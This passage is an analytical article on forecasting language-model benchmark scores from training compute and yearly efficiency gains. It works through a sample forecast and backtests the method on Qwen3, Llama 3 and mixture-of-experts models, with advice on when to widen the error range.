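Suppose a developer's best public model used 10^24 FLOP and scored 57% on MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing. Nine months later, the developer discloses that it has trained a new model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the 0.789 slope from the MIT study, the forecast has three steps:

1. Five times the compute adds 0.789 × log10(5) = 0.55 log-odds, which raises the score to 70%.
2. Nine months of progress at 3x a year gives a multiplier of 2.3. This adds 0.789 × log10(2.3) = 0.28 log-odds and raises the forecast to 75%.
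3. If the multiplier could be wrong by a factor of 4 in either direction, the forecast could be off by 0.789 × log10(4) = 0.475 log-odds, giving a range of roughly 65% to 83%.

On a log scale, a factor of 4 is about twice the typical miss in the table and about the same as the typical residual in the MIT study. It allows a multiplier from 0.6 to 9. The score range would be narrower, at 69% to 80%, with the slope of 0.467 for larger models, because errors in compute would then have less effect on the score.

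The choice of yearly rate has a limited effect on the central forecast, which would stay within the 65% to 83% range under each of the following estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2x to 6x a year, which would put the forecast between 73% and 78%. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates about 1.6x a year with data and model size held fixed, which would give 72%. MIRI's median catch-up rate of 16x would give 82%.

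More extreme rates are possible. Epoch AI reports that, with updated data, the 95% interval around the historical rate of 3x a year widens to 1.5x to 64x. At 64x, the nine-month multiplier would be 23 and the forecast would be 87%. In the other direction, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates that gains independent of scale were only about 1.09x a year between 2012 and 2023. If most progress does depend on scale, a developer that doesn't increase its training compute may gain much less than 3x a year.

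The slope is also uncertain, but for a fivefold increase in compute, an error of one standard error (0.192) would change the first step by only 0.13 log-odds. The change would be greater for a larger increase in compute.

### Testing the method on Qwen3

Qwen3 is a good generation for a backtest because Alibaba tested it with the same software as Qwen2.5 and disclosed the training tokens for both. The forecast below uses only the five dense Qwen2.5 models from 3B to 72B and the compute of each Qwen3 model. The line through the Qwen2.5 models' MMLU scores rises by 0.84 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute. Compute efficiency growing at 3x a year would increase by a factor of 1.9 in seven months.

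| Qwen3 model | Training compute (FLOP) | Old curve alone | With 3x a year | Range for a factor of 4 | Actual MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 3.7 × 10^23 | 68.3% | 73.1% | 62% to 82% | 62.6% |
| 4B | 8.6 × 10^23 | 74.6% | 78.8% | 69% to 86% | 73.0% |
| 8B | 1.7 × 10^24 | 79.0% | 82.7% | 74% to 89% | 76.9% |
| 14B | 3.0 × 10^24 | 82.3% | 85.4% | 78% to 91% | 81.1% |
| 32B | 6.9 × 10^24 | 86.3% | 88.8% | 83% to 93% | 83.6% |
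| 30B-A3B | 6.5 × 10^23 | 72.6% | 77.0% | 67% to 85% | 81.4% |
| 235B-A22B | 4.8 × 10^24 | 84.6% | 87.5% | 81% to 92% | 87.8% |

All seven scores fall within the range, but the central forecasts are off by 5.2 points on average, compared with 3.6 points for the old curve alone. All five dense models score below their central forecasts, and the 1.7B and 32B are barely within the range. The two mixture-of-experts models score above their central forecasts, the smaller one by more than 4 points.

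Over-training probably explains much of the dense models' shortfall, and someone who knew their sizes and token counts could have corrected for it. After correction, their median multiplier is 1.4, while the forecast assumes 1.9. At a score of 80%, that difference produces an error of no more than about two points. The mixture-of-experts models did better because the line was based only on dense models.

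On MATH, the same method of allowing for progress predicts the five dense models' scores with an average error of 2.7 points, compared with 3.5 for the old curve alone. This fits Zhang and colleagues' evidence that mathematics scores keep rising at fixed compute, although Qwen2.5's MATH curve is unreliable because the model memorised test problems.

The test is easier than a real forecast in two ways. The table that supports the factor-of-4 range includes the Qwen results, so the range isn't independent of the outcome. Also, no Qwen3 model used more or less compute than the Qwen2.5 models had already spanned, whereas forecasts for an unreleased flagship usually have to extrapolate beyond the compute of earlier models.

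Llama 3 70B used 7.5 times the compute of Llama 2 70B. The earlier forecast, which used the same method, was that it would score 89% on MMLU, but it scored 79.5%. Allowing for a factor of 4 in each direction gives a range from 82% to 94%, which is still too high.

### When to widen the range

A new architecture is probably the clearest reason to expect a larger error. Relative to the dense Qwen2.5 line, Qwen3-30B-A3B has a multiplier of 3.9, while most of the dense Qwen3 models are below 1. Zhang and colleagues warn that a new architecture or type of recipe could raise their ceiling at the same compute. Outsiders who know that a developer is moving to a mixture of experts, or making one much sparser, should raise the top of the range more than they lower the bottom.

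A new generation can still gain less efficiency than earlier ones suggest, because a new method can disappoint when a developer scales it up. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A developer would normally notice this before finishing an expensive run, but it might have to return to an older training method and lose the expected gain.

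Forecasts are harder to adjust for a rebuilt team. Muse Spark is the only case among these families, and its gain of more than tenfold comes from Meta's own tests. One case can't show whether such changes usually help. If the new team keeps little of the old data, code or staff, it is more like a new developer, and the old models are a weaker guide to its efficiency. Differences between developers then become relevant, and in the MIT study they often exceed a factor of 3. Widening the error to a factor of 10 in each direction would turn the earlier forecast of 75% into a range from 58% to 87%.

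Distillation mainly affects the top of the range, because it lets a model reach a given score with less compute of its own. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. A forecast for a small model should allow for a similar jump if the developer has a much stronger model to distill from. The allowance can be smaller for a developer's largest model, unless the developer may have distilled from another company's model.

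Even a few test results for the new model can narrow the range again. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted the scores of newly released models from older models' scores and some of the new model's own results, without compute figures. For eight models from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-4.1, the median error was 6 to 12 points with one known score, 3 to 8 points with five, and less than 4 points with ten. DeepSeek-R1 was among the hardest to predict from a single score, with an error of 12 points, perhaps because few of the older models had learned to reason at length. For Llama 4 Maverick, whose compute predicts its abilities poorly, five scores reduced the error to about 4 points.
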